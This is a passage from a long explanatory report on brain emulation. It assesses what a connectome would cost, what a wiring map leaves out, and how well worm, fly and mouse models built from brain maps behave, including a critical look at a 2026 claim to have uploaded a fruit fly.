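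Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. His estimate and Wellcome's differ mainly over proofreading, which makes up more than 95 per cent of Wellcome's total. Wellcome's proofreading would cost between $100 and $300 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons, while Schons's entire budget is about $1.40 a neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 a neuron, so he is counting on a price about 70 times lower, even though mouse neurons are larger and more complicated.

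The best evidence for a lower price is the improvement in tracing software, but that alone doesn't bring the cost down to $100 million. If proofreading a whole mouse brain cost no more than imaging it, as Zanichelli and colleagues think is now possible for small samples, the map would still cost $400 million to $600 million at Wellcome's imaging costs. To reach Schons's figure, expansion microscopy would also have to make imaging much cheaper.

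At the speed he gives for PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic microns an hour, proofreading a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of computing, a thousand machines could finish in about ten months. If people had to do the work at $30 an hour, it would cost over $220 million, more than twice Schons's budget, unless barcodes removed most of it. His estimate is better read as a target that the three techniques might reach together than as a quotation based on finished projects. Even so, Wellcome's proofreading figure now looks too high, because it predates PATHFINDER.

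### Scaling up to a human brain

According to a 2026 forum post written with help from an AI model, mapping a human brain would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years of imaging and about 300 billion hours of proofreading. The multiplication is correct for both estimates, but some of the inputs are shaky.

For imaging, the author multiplied 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain by 2,400, the ratio of the two brains' volumes. Nobody has done the mouse scan, although the post describes it as if 20 microscopes had already run for four years. The 80 microscope-years follow from the speed of the best electron microscopes. A mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels measuring 10 nanometres on a side, and a microscope that images 200 million a second would need 79 years. The post gives a range of 100 million to 200 million a second, and at the lower speed the human total doubles to about 380,000 microscope-years.

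Actual projects have been slower still. Nowinski reports that the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took five microscopes almost six months, or nearly 2.5 microscope-years. The human sample took one microscope-year. At those rates, a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need between 1.2 million and 3 million microscope-years. Part of the difference from the post's estimate comes from resolution, since the voxels in the human sample had about half the volume used in that estimate. Closing the rest of the gap would require faster machines that rarely stop.

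Even 190,000 microscope-years would mean running 19,000 electron microscopes for ten years. The post estimates that the scan would cost around $100 billion. It puts the cost of one microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, and maintenance over three to five years at about the same amount. If each microscope lasted five years, the project would need 38,000 of them, and buying and maintaining them would cost between $38 billion and $760 billion.

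The proofreading estimate multiplies 86 billion neurons by 3.5 hours each to get 301 billion hours, or about 150 million person-years. The post takes the 3.5 hours from the human cortex sample, in which people had fully proofread only 104 neurons. The rate is plausible for the cortex, since it would match Wellcome's $100 to $300 a neuron if proofreading cost about $29 to $86 an hour. But it is a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Most of the brain's neurons are crowded into the cerebellum, so they must be small and should take less time to check. At 3.5 hours each, the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would take 56 billion hours.

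Better software changes this total more than a better count of neurons would. At the speed Schons gives for PATHFINDER, 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 18 billion hours. That is 9 million person-years, far too much for people to do. As computing time it would be about two million machine-years, which is enormous but not absurd if the software keeps improving.

Storage is a large problem, though a smaller one than labour. Zanichelli and colleagues put the raw images of a mouse brain at about one exabyte (a million terabytes), at two bytes per voxel. Wellcome's estimate was half that, 500 petabytes, which is what the same voxels would take at one byte each. A human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Scaling up the 1.4 petabytes of the human sample gives a similar figure, about 1.7 zettabytes. The best compression methods shrink such images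 by up to 128 times, which would leave roughly 16 to 22 exabytes. Researchers could also discard many of the images after extracting the wiring, but they could not then check it against those images.

Expansion microscopy might bring down the imaging cost, but LICONN, the version that already works, is slow. According to the forum post, it imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. One microscope running continuously would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take around 900,000 microscope-years, more than the post's figure for electron microscopes. Some light microscopes collect voxels 56 times as quickly, but not yet at a fine enough resolution. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's tissue preparation, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, at a cost of perhaps $4 billion by the post's estimate. A government could afford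 that, but the estimate depends on a machine nobody has built and leaves out most of the cost of tracing.

Preserved brain tissue keeps, so researchers who map it can take as long as they like and add microscopes as money allows, an advantage over recording a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider mapping a mammal's brain difficult but not subject to the same physical limits as recording all its neurons at once. Money and better software could produce a human map sooner, but are very unlikely to do so by 2030, the end of the period in which Vinge expected the singularity, because the most hopeful estimate for a mouse is still about five years.

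## Can a brain be copied from its map without being understood?

A complete human connectome would describe dead tissue. To turn it into a working copy of the brain, engineers would also have to know how the parts behave, such as how a neuron responds to its inputs and how a synapse changes with use. It's less obvious that they would need to know how the parts together produce thought. If they don't need to know that, brain science could lead to a singularity without anyone ever explaining the brain.

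### Rules for the parts

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, makes the fullest case for copying a brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation needs a database of low-level facts about a brain and "local update rules" that determine how the brain's state changes from moment to moment. They considered why a piece of cortex is organized the way it is to be a logically separate question. They wrote that people might learn everything about the brain's parts and interactions and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence.

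They also state the idea mathematically. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t and I its input. The next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where f is the set of update rules, and the brain's output is some function of its state. A copy has its own state and its own rules, F. If it starts in nearly the same state, gets the same inputs and produces nearly the same outputs, it is a simulation. It is an emulation if F is also the same as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. The builders of an emulation have to know f and the starting state, but they don't need a theory of what f achieves.

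No copy could match a brain spike for spike for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in a copy's starting state can grow until it diverges from the original. But brains can think despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than that noise.

Cannon relied on much the same idea when he told Allen that people "need only scan and model" their brains. He accepted that a scan must capture how the brain functions over time as well as its structure, and cited functional MRI as a reason to expect that scanning could do both. This was a poor example because it is too coarse to supply rules for single neurons.

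Allen and Greaves compared the brain to a bird. In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, they wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because "we also need to know how everything functions together". That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a wiring diagram is enough, but a weaker one to Sandberg and Bostrom, who also ask for the rules governing how the parts behave. A programmer who knew how stiff each feather was, how hard each muscle pulled and how air moves around a solid surface could use a computer to work out whether the bird would stay up, even with no theory of lift.

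Sandberg and Bostrom agree with Allen's point, as AI Impacts outlines it, that scans of the brain are not enough without knowledge of its parts. They differ from him mainly over how soon anyone will have that knowledge.

But if the simulated bird fell out of the air, the programmer would need some idea of how birds fly to find the mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that brain emulation, too, "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to decide which data matter and some knowledge of a brain's higher functions to test the copy. They expected the builders of the first emulation to have a broad understanding of many low-level processes but to be far from fully understanding the mind.

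### How fine the copy must be

How much the builders need to understand depends on how much detail they copy. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala. Each level from 4 to 10 adds to the one before it.

| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
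| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Neurons that spike, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8 | The ways in which proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | The positions of those complexes, and the cell's internal geometry |
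| 10 | Single molecules and their random behaviour |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Someone building a model at level 1 has to know how thinking works, because the model contains nothing else. At level 10, the rules are mostly the mechanics of molecules, which scientists understand much better, but the builder has to measure an enormous number of molecules and compute their behavior. People can therefore make up for not understanding the brain by copying it in finer detail, until the scanning or computing becomes impossible.

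In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. The first emulations could well need more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out. For levels 4 to 6, the participants thought a scan would have to resolve about 5 nanometres within each slice and 50 nanometres between slices. The electron microscopes that imaged the human cortex sample already had finer resolution than that, but they did not reveal most of the chemistry that levels 5 and 6 require.

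Whole brain emulation depends on the brain having a level below which detail stops mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation". A computer has such a level, since one can follow its bits and ignore the exact currents in its wires. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked such a level, as turbulent fluids do. They cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decision. This counts against models that average over many neurons, but it doesn't show that single molecules matter.

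Sandberg and Bostrom require more of an emulation than a complete scan or a full database of the brain's parts. They distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. A singularity would probably need only the generic kind, because designing better minds doesn't require any one person's memories. Errors that would spoil an individual emulation might therefore not matter.

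### What a wiring map leaves out

In the equation above, the wiring is part of x, the brain's state. A connectome omits much of the rest of x and nearly all of f.

The strength of each synapse is one of the things the map leaves out. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so the images give a rough clue, but strength also depends on how much transmitter the first neuron releases and which receptors the second one has. Electron microscopes reveal little of this chemistry. The same transmitter can excite one neuron and inhibit another if their receptors differ, so someone who guessed the receptors wrongly could even mistake excitation for inhibition.

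A neuron's response also depends on its ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane. The types and positions of these channels affect how easily the neuron fires and how its dendrites combine inputs. Two neurons with the same shape and connections could therefore respond differently.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how groups of neurons respond, so one wiring diagram can support several patterns of behaviour. Hormones and growth factors also affect thinking, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides (small, protein-like signalling molecules) across a living brain is even harder than recording its neurons, and that most models still omit neuromodulation. Some of these chemicals drift through the tissue and act on neurons that share no synapse with the cell that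 released them, as in the worm *C. elegans*.

A map can include glia, but nobody knows how much detail a model needs about what they do.

For a singularity, the map's most serious omission may be plasticity, the ability of synapses to change. Synapses change strength over fractions of a second and over hours, and new ones form over days or weeks. To find the rules behind these changes, researchers would like to see the same synapses before and after an experience, but the methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so they can image each brain only once. A copy with fixed synapses might answer a question sensibly, but it could not form lasting memories, so it would struggle with any scientific problem that took more than a few minutes.

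People's brains probably differ much more in their wiring than in the rules by which neurons work. If so, researchers could work out the rules once, from animals and living human cells in the laboratory, and use them in every later copy. That would require a large research programme on neurons and synapses, but not a theory of thought.

### Different settings, same activity

Researchers might also fill the gaps by recording a living brain and adjusting a model until the model's activity matches the recording. But different settings may match equally well, a problem known as parameter degeneracy.

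For example, suppose neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B, which always fire together, and C's firing rate is proportional to the total strength of its input. If the total is 10, the connections from A and B might have strengths of 9 and 1, 5 and 5, or 2 and 8. A recording of all three neurons would look the same in each case, however long it ran, because it would reflect only the total. Silencing A would distinguish the cases, because C's firing rate would fall by 90 per cent in the first, 50 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third.

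The neurobiologist Eve Marder studies a real circuit with this problem, one that controls rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In 2004 she and two colleagues published simulations of more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit. They found that very different combinations of synaptic strengths and neuron properties could produce almost identical rhythms. Biologists know this circuit unusually well. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom could name only a few networks of neurons whose models were not far simpler than the real thing, and this circuit belongs to one of them.

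Degeneracy also helps the builders of a generic human mind. If many settings make a working circuit, they don't have to find the exact settings of any one brain. But models that match under the conditions of a recording can differ under other conditions, as the three versions of neuron C do once A falls silent. A copy meant to invent new things would often be in situations that nobody had recorded.

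Researchers therefore need to interfere with neurons as well as watch them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to do this for every neuron in a small nervous system such as the worm's, using light to switch cells on and off. They add that it is exceptionally rare to have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal.

Such an experiment may be physically impossible in a human brain. Mark Humphries argues in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* that if light is the only tool precise enough, nobody could record and stimulate a large share of human neurons at once. Light scatters in tissue and also heats it, and the heat alters the activity being measured. Inserting lenses to reach deeper structures would damage neurons. Anyone copying a human brain would then have to infer most settings from molecular maps and experiments on smaller pieces of tissue.

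### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked what neuroscientists would learn from perfect data. They applied the field's standard methods to the MOS 6502, the chip that powered the Apple I computer. They could check every finding against how the chip actually works, because engineers understand it completely.

Another team had already made the chip's "connectome" by removing the casing with acid, photographing the silicon through a microscope and tracing the connections of 3,510 transistors. A program based on this map could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours, though they simulated only ten seconds of each, without player input.

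First they damaged the chip. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 stopped every game, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors in the last group carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need in those few seconds and the others did not. A neuroscientist who saw these results might wrongly conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

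The recordings were misleading too. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. The spiking of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the ones they examined had no direct part in setting that brightness. When they averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, they got rhythms that looked much like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. They also used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It detected some real influences between parts of the chip, but missed one and falsely indicated another.

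A combined analysis of all the transistors identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how a processor fetches an instruction and carries it out, which is what computer science students learn.

The experiment mostly failed to explain the chip, but the copy worked perfectly. The program could run the games from the wiring map because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom would predict this result. Some understanding of circuits still helped, because the photographs did not show another 1,018 transistors, which the researchers had to infer from the layout of the rest. Jonas and Kording also point out that neurons are vastly more complex than transistors and do not respond the same way every time.

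Critics thought the comparison unfair. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls it "provocative, but misleading". He says a chip's software is separate from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware", which changes whenever someone learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones.

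Most of these differences would make a brain harder to decipher than a chip. If a spare circuit takes over, for instance, an experimenter who destroys the original may see no effect. Sejnowski makes a better point, that evolution has specialized the brain for tasks such as spotting an angry face, so a search for parts with particular jobs may succeed more often in a brain than in a chip built to run any program. Jonas and Kording accept that damage to single neurons in a worm can clearly change its behaviour. They also think they would have learned more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, or had known in advance that processors contain adders. Their results are a good reason to doubt that more data will explain the brain without better theories, but they leave open whether better theories would succeed.

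### Understanding neurons and understanding thought

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about how to study a radio. A biologist removes a transistor from each of a hundred radios and listens for a change. An engineer traces the components and draws the circuit. Brown writes that the engineer has then both understood the radio and learned enough to reproduce it. Drawing the circuit gives him both because he already knows how circuits work. An assembler who knew only what each component was could build a radio from the same drawing without being able to explain how it picks out a station.

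One attempt to define understanding, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), treats reverse engineering as summarizing a system faithfully, so a stored simulation of the entire system does not qualify. By that definition, a perfect emulation could exist before anyone had reverse engineered the brain. Copying a brain does not require an account of cognition, but it does require a good account of the components, at whatever level the builders choose, and enough knowledge of behaviour to test the result.

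Such an account may still be possible. Engineers understand computers in layers. Transistors make up gates, gates make up larger modules, and engineers can move between these layers without following every transistor. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* argues that natural selection has given brains modular hierarchies too, though of a different kind, and that scientists could use them to explain thinking in terms of neurons.

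Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) put that question to 12 researchers, and most thought that complete understanding might never be possible. Julia Harris could not foresee a point at which people could say they had understood the brain. Peter Dayan put the chance of a complete understanding, with nothing left unspecified, at "essentially zero", but he would be satisfied with a coarser model that answered most of his questions.

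Humphries reaches a similar conclusion by multiplying probabilities. He argues that people can understand the brain completely only if the knowledge is finite, they can get at it, and they can grasp it. If each condition had a probability of 0.79, the probability of all three would be 0.79³, or about 0.49. The 0.79 is only an illustration, and the calculation treats the conditions as independent. He also notes that AI researchers have become much better at predicting things than at understanding them, and thinks prediction may be enough to repair a brain that goes wrong.

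These doubts are about complete understanding, so they wouldn't stop someone from copying a brain. Some of the 12 researchers' remarks about smaller parts of the brain are more worrying. Megha Sehgal said that "we barely understand how a single neuron computes information". Arjun Bharioke, who would not count a replica of the brain as understanding it, said that researchers given a circuit of neurons don't even have general rules for guessing what it will do. A copy would need those rules. Sehgal may be asking for more than copying requires, since a model of a neuron can be accurate without explaining what the neuron computes. Researchers can test their rules by building models from the maps of small brains and comparing them with the living animals.

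## Do computer models built from brain maps behave like brains?

The best models built from brain maps predict particular responses of a small animal well, but none reproduces everything the animal does. No map contains all the numbers a model needs, so the builders measure the rest, guess them, or adjust them until the output looks right. When a model behaves like the animal, its behaviour may come from the map or from what the builders added. It would show that mapping a brain is a way to copy one only if it came from the map.

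### The worm

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and modellers have been trying to turn it into a working simulation since at least 1991. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. It connects c302, a model of the nervous system, to Sibernetic, a model of the worm's body in fluid or gel. The project's overview, *OpenWorm*, describes a platform on which biologists could delete any part of the simulated animal and see what changes.

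OpenWorm took its connections from the 1986 map, but had much less data on the neurons themselves. Researchers have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels electrically, so the team estimated the others from related channels in other species. The team checked the model by comparing its movements with tracks of real worms, and its neural activity with recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm can crawl but can't yet follow a smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. In the version the project described in 2018, signals ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the simulated worm could not react to its surroundings.

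In 2024, Zhao and colleagues introduced BAAIWorm, a model worm in which signals travel both ways between brain and body. It includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 microns long, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and estimated the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, without requiring each synapse to match its known transmitter. The model worm has 96 muscles and zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does.

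Zhao and colleagues scored the network by comparing how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in the recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since they had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, this error mostly measures how good the fit was. Removing the synapses or the neurons' branches spoiled the simulated worm's forward motion. The model's movement therefore depends on its wiring, though not necessarily in the way a real worm's does.

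Simeon and colleagues (also 2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using anatomical data. They trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. For one type of network, doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting 180 time steps (about two minutes) instead of 20 would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the network would still have no senses or body.

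Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for four decades, but nobody has reproduced the whole animal, for several reasons. Most of the worm's neurons still lack basic electrical measurements. One of the larger sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the head, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two pictures a second. None of the simulations includes neuropeptides, although biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs and some of these signals act within seconds. Up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections may also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model that combines wiring, ion channels and activity from different worms may not describe any actual worm.

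Some of these gaps exist because few people have tried to fill them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that research on the worm needs a single institute with every kind of expertise. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The worm is good evidence that a wiring map is not enough by itself, but much weaker evidence that a map plus the missing measurements would fail, because nobody has collected those measurements yet.

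### One rule for every neuron in the fly

A very simple model of the fruit fly's brain has done surprisingly well, even though that brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from the female fly's brain map, all following the same rule.

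Each neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards rest over about 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike excites or inhibits the neurons downstream, in proportion to the number of synapses that lead to each one. That input fades over about 5 milliseconds. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In symbols, the voltage v changes at the rate

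dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

where g is the fading input, v_rest is the resting voltage and T is 20 milliseconds.

The synapse counts came from the map. Software had predicted which transmitter each neuron releases, and the model used this prediction to set whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The voltages and times came from earlier experiments and models. Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says they found this value by trial and error. With these values, the equation implies that a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once, or if fewer act repeatedly.

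The main test was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. The response therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring.

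They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region would make the proboscis extend if activated. The model picked 11. The team then used light to activate each type in living flies. The proboscis extended for 10 of the 11 types the model had picked and for four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types made the proboscis extend, so guessing "no extension" every time would have scored 87 per cent. It is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm.

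Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Without the set of 106, which contained many easy negatives, the figure was 84 per cent. Some of the successes were new discoveries. Biologists had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons helped attract flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, one group of touch neurons makes 103 synapses on a key cell and another makes 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly.

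The model's failures also make sense. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that hasn't been excited has no effect. This is probably why the model missed one cell type, Phantom. It also missed Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model doesn't include hunger, learning or electrical synapses. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly in circuits that depend heavily on chemicals released outside synapses, as the worm's do. They tested short paths from a sense organ to a movement, which are much easier to reproduce than a fly's behavior over an afternoon.

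### Learning the missing numbers from a task

When a brain map leaves out most of a neuron's properties, researchers can try to infer them from the task the circuit performs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They had wiring data for 64 cell types and copied the pattern across the visual field, because the fly's eye repeats the same circuit hundreds of times. The resulting network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

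They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers: the resting voltage and response speed of each type, and the strength of a synapse between each pair of connected types. Then they fed video clips to the network and used backpropagation to adjust these numbers until it could detect how things in the clips were moving. They didn't train it on recordings of neurons, so they could use those recordings to test it.

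The researchers trained 50 networks with the same wiring and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Taken together, the ten networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which biologists had measured it, and the best single network did so for 30. The networks also correctly predicted which two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect the direction of motion.

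Lappalainen and colleagues then removed the training and the detailed wiring, one at a time. A network with the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted light and dark preferences well, but direction preferences poorly. A trained network given only which types of cell connect to which also did poorly. So the network needed the detailed map and training on the task to predict both kinds of preference well.

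The 50 networks also show parameter degeneracy. One kind of T4 neuron detects upward motion in real flies. In some of the networks it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in others it had no preference. The networks that preferred upward motion had an average error of 5.297 on the task, and those that preferred downward motion had 5.316, a difference of less than half a per cent. The researchers could hardly have told from task error alone which networks were right. Measuring that neuron's preference in real flies would have shown which were right, and also which way two of the neurons feeding it respond.

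The method would be hard to use on a larger brain because it requires knowing what the circuit is for. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, and computer scientists already had a suitable training task, but nobody has a comparable description of what the human prefrontal cortex does. The method also works better when the wiring is sparse. In a separate test, Lappalainen and colleagues made artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then tried to recover the activity of their neurons from their wiring and the task. The typical correlation between the recovered and true activity was 0.85 for networks with 10 per cent of the possible connections and 0.38 for those with 80 per cent. Adding a rough measure of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

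### The "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a fly whose simulated brain controlled a simulated body. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a real uploaded animal". In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats.

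Two days later Eon Systems published a more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which credits the work to Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares and Philip Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 brain model. They combined that model with Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system and with NeuroMechFly, a published model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and the activity of a few output neurons steers the body.

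The team chose the links between brain and body by hand. Two types of neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning. Another, oDN1, sets the forward speed, a group of antennal neurons starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. Earlier experiments had tied each of these neurons to its behaviour, but a real fly has more than 1,000 such descending neurons, and they work in groups. The team also had to decide how much a given firing rate should turn the simulated fly. Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, move the legs. Other researchers had already trained these controllers to imitate how flies walk. Eon Systems compares the arrangement to driving a car with a steering wheel, accelerator and brake. It also describes the simulated fly's vision as somewhat "decorative", because what the fly sees has little effect on what it does.

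Andregg's 91 per cent figure matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper. If it came from there, it describes a brain model without a body, and mostly measures predictions about which neurons affect which others. It does not mean the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91 per cent of the time.

Neuroscientists quickly objected. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) cites two who spoke to The Verge. Shahab Bakhtiari, of the University of Montreal, said that the company's blog post was not enough to validate its claims, and Alexander Bates, of Harvard, had expected a detailed account of the whole method. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a senior author of the visual-system study, said that any random network might produce a walking fly if it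 were connected to the body this way.

Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington tried something close to that. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success, to train a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, but the skill must have come from the training, because a worm has no legs and its wiring can hardly contain instructions for walking on six.

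This is a strong argument against treating a walking fly as evidence that its brain model is right, but it leaves open whether the fly's wiring contributes anything else to Eon's demonstration. It might, because shuffling the connections in the 2024 model almost abolished the response to sugar. Researchers could test this by putting a shuffled brain into Eon's virtual body and checking whether the fly still finds food, grooms and eats at the right times. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon Systems also says that nobody should take it as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

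The publication of the male fly's map in September 2026 prompted many similar demonstrations. Independent developers connected the map to *DOOM*, *Super Mario 64* and *Minecraft*. In the *DOOM* version, according to IlSoftware.it, the developer decided which cells would make the player move, turn or shoot. Mineault investigated a simulated fly that appeared to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. He found that its developer had trained it heavily on one track, and that it couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. He considers running a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

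### Fish, mice and prediction contests

Since many kinds of model can produce plausible behaviour, researchers have begun to set common tests. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first standard benchmarks for predicting a brain's future activity from its past activity and its wiring. One of them, ZAPBench, uses recordings of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, and researchers are also mapping the wiring of that same fish. Once they finish the map, they can measure how much it improves the predictions. It might add very little over short periods, since recent activity is already a good guide to what happens next. A benchmark that also scored predictions of what happens after someone silences a neuron would be harder to pass without the right mechanism.

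Models of the mouse brain are much larger, but are based on much less complete maps. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The largest finished map of mouse cortex covers only about a cubic millimetre, so the modellers could not copy each connection and instead generated them from data on how cell types and cortical regions usually connect. The run showed that a computer can simulate that many neurons in detail, but not that the model sees, learns or decides as a mouse does.

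Computing power is no longer the main obstacle at this scale, at least for simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating the entire mouse brain would require about 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion calculations a second), which one modern graphics chip can supply, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven such chips. Moving data between the chips fast enough is harder. Other teams have used large clusters to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons. Nobody has a human wiring map to put in these simulations, so their size is little indication of how closely they resemble a brain.

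Another kind of mouse model starts from recordings instead of wiring. In 2025 researchers connected with the MICrONS project, which mapped the cubic millimetre, published an AI model trained on the activity of neurons in the visual cortex while mice watched videos. It predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of image that were not in its training, such as patterns of moving dots. The researchers could adapt it to a new mouse with a little extra data. Experimenters can show such a model far more pictures than they could show a mouse, then check the most interesting results in a living animal.

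The AI model simulates only the response to a stimulus and is not an emulation. It is still useful for neuroscience, and it suggests that accurate recordings of brain activity may be more useful than an accurate brain map for some purposes.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed simulations of brain tissue. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he promised that a hologram would talk to the audience if he succeeded. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) noted on the tenth anniversary of the talk that he had not simulated a human brain.

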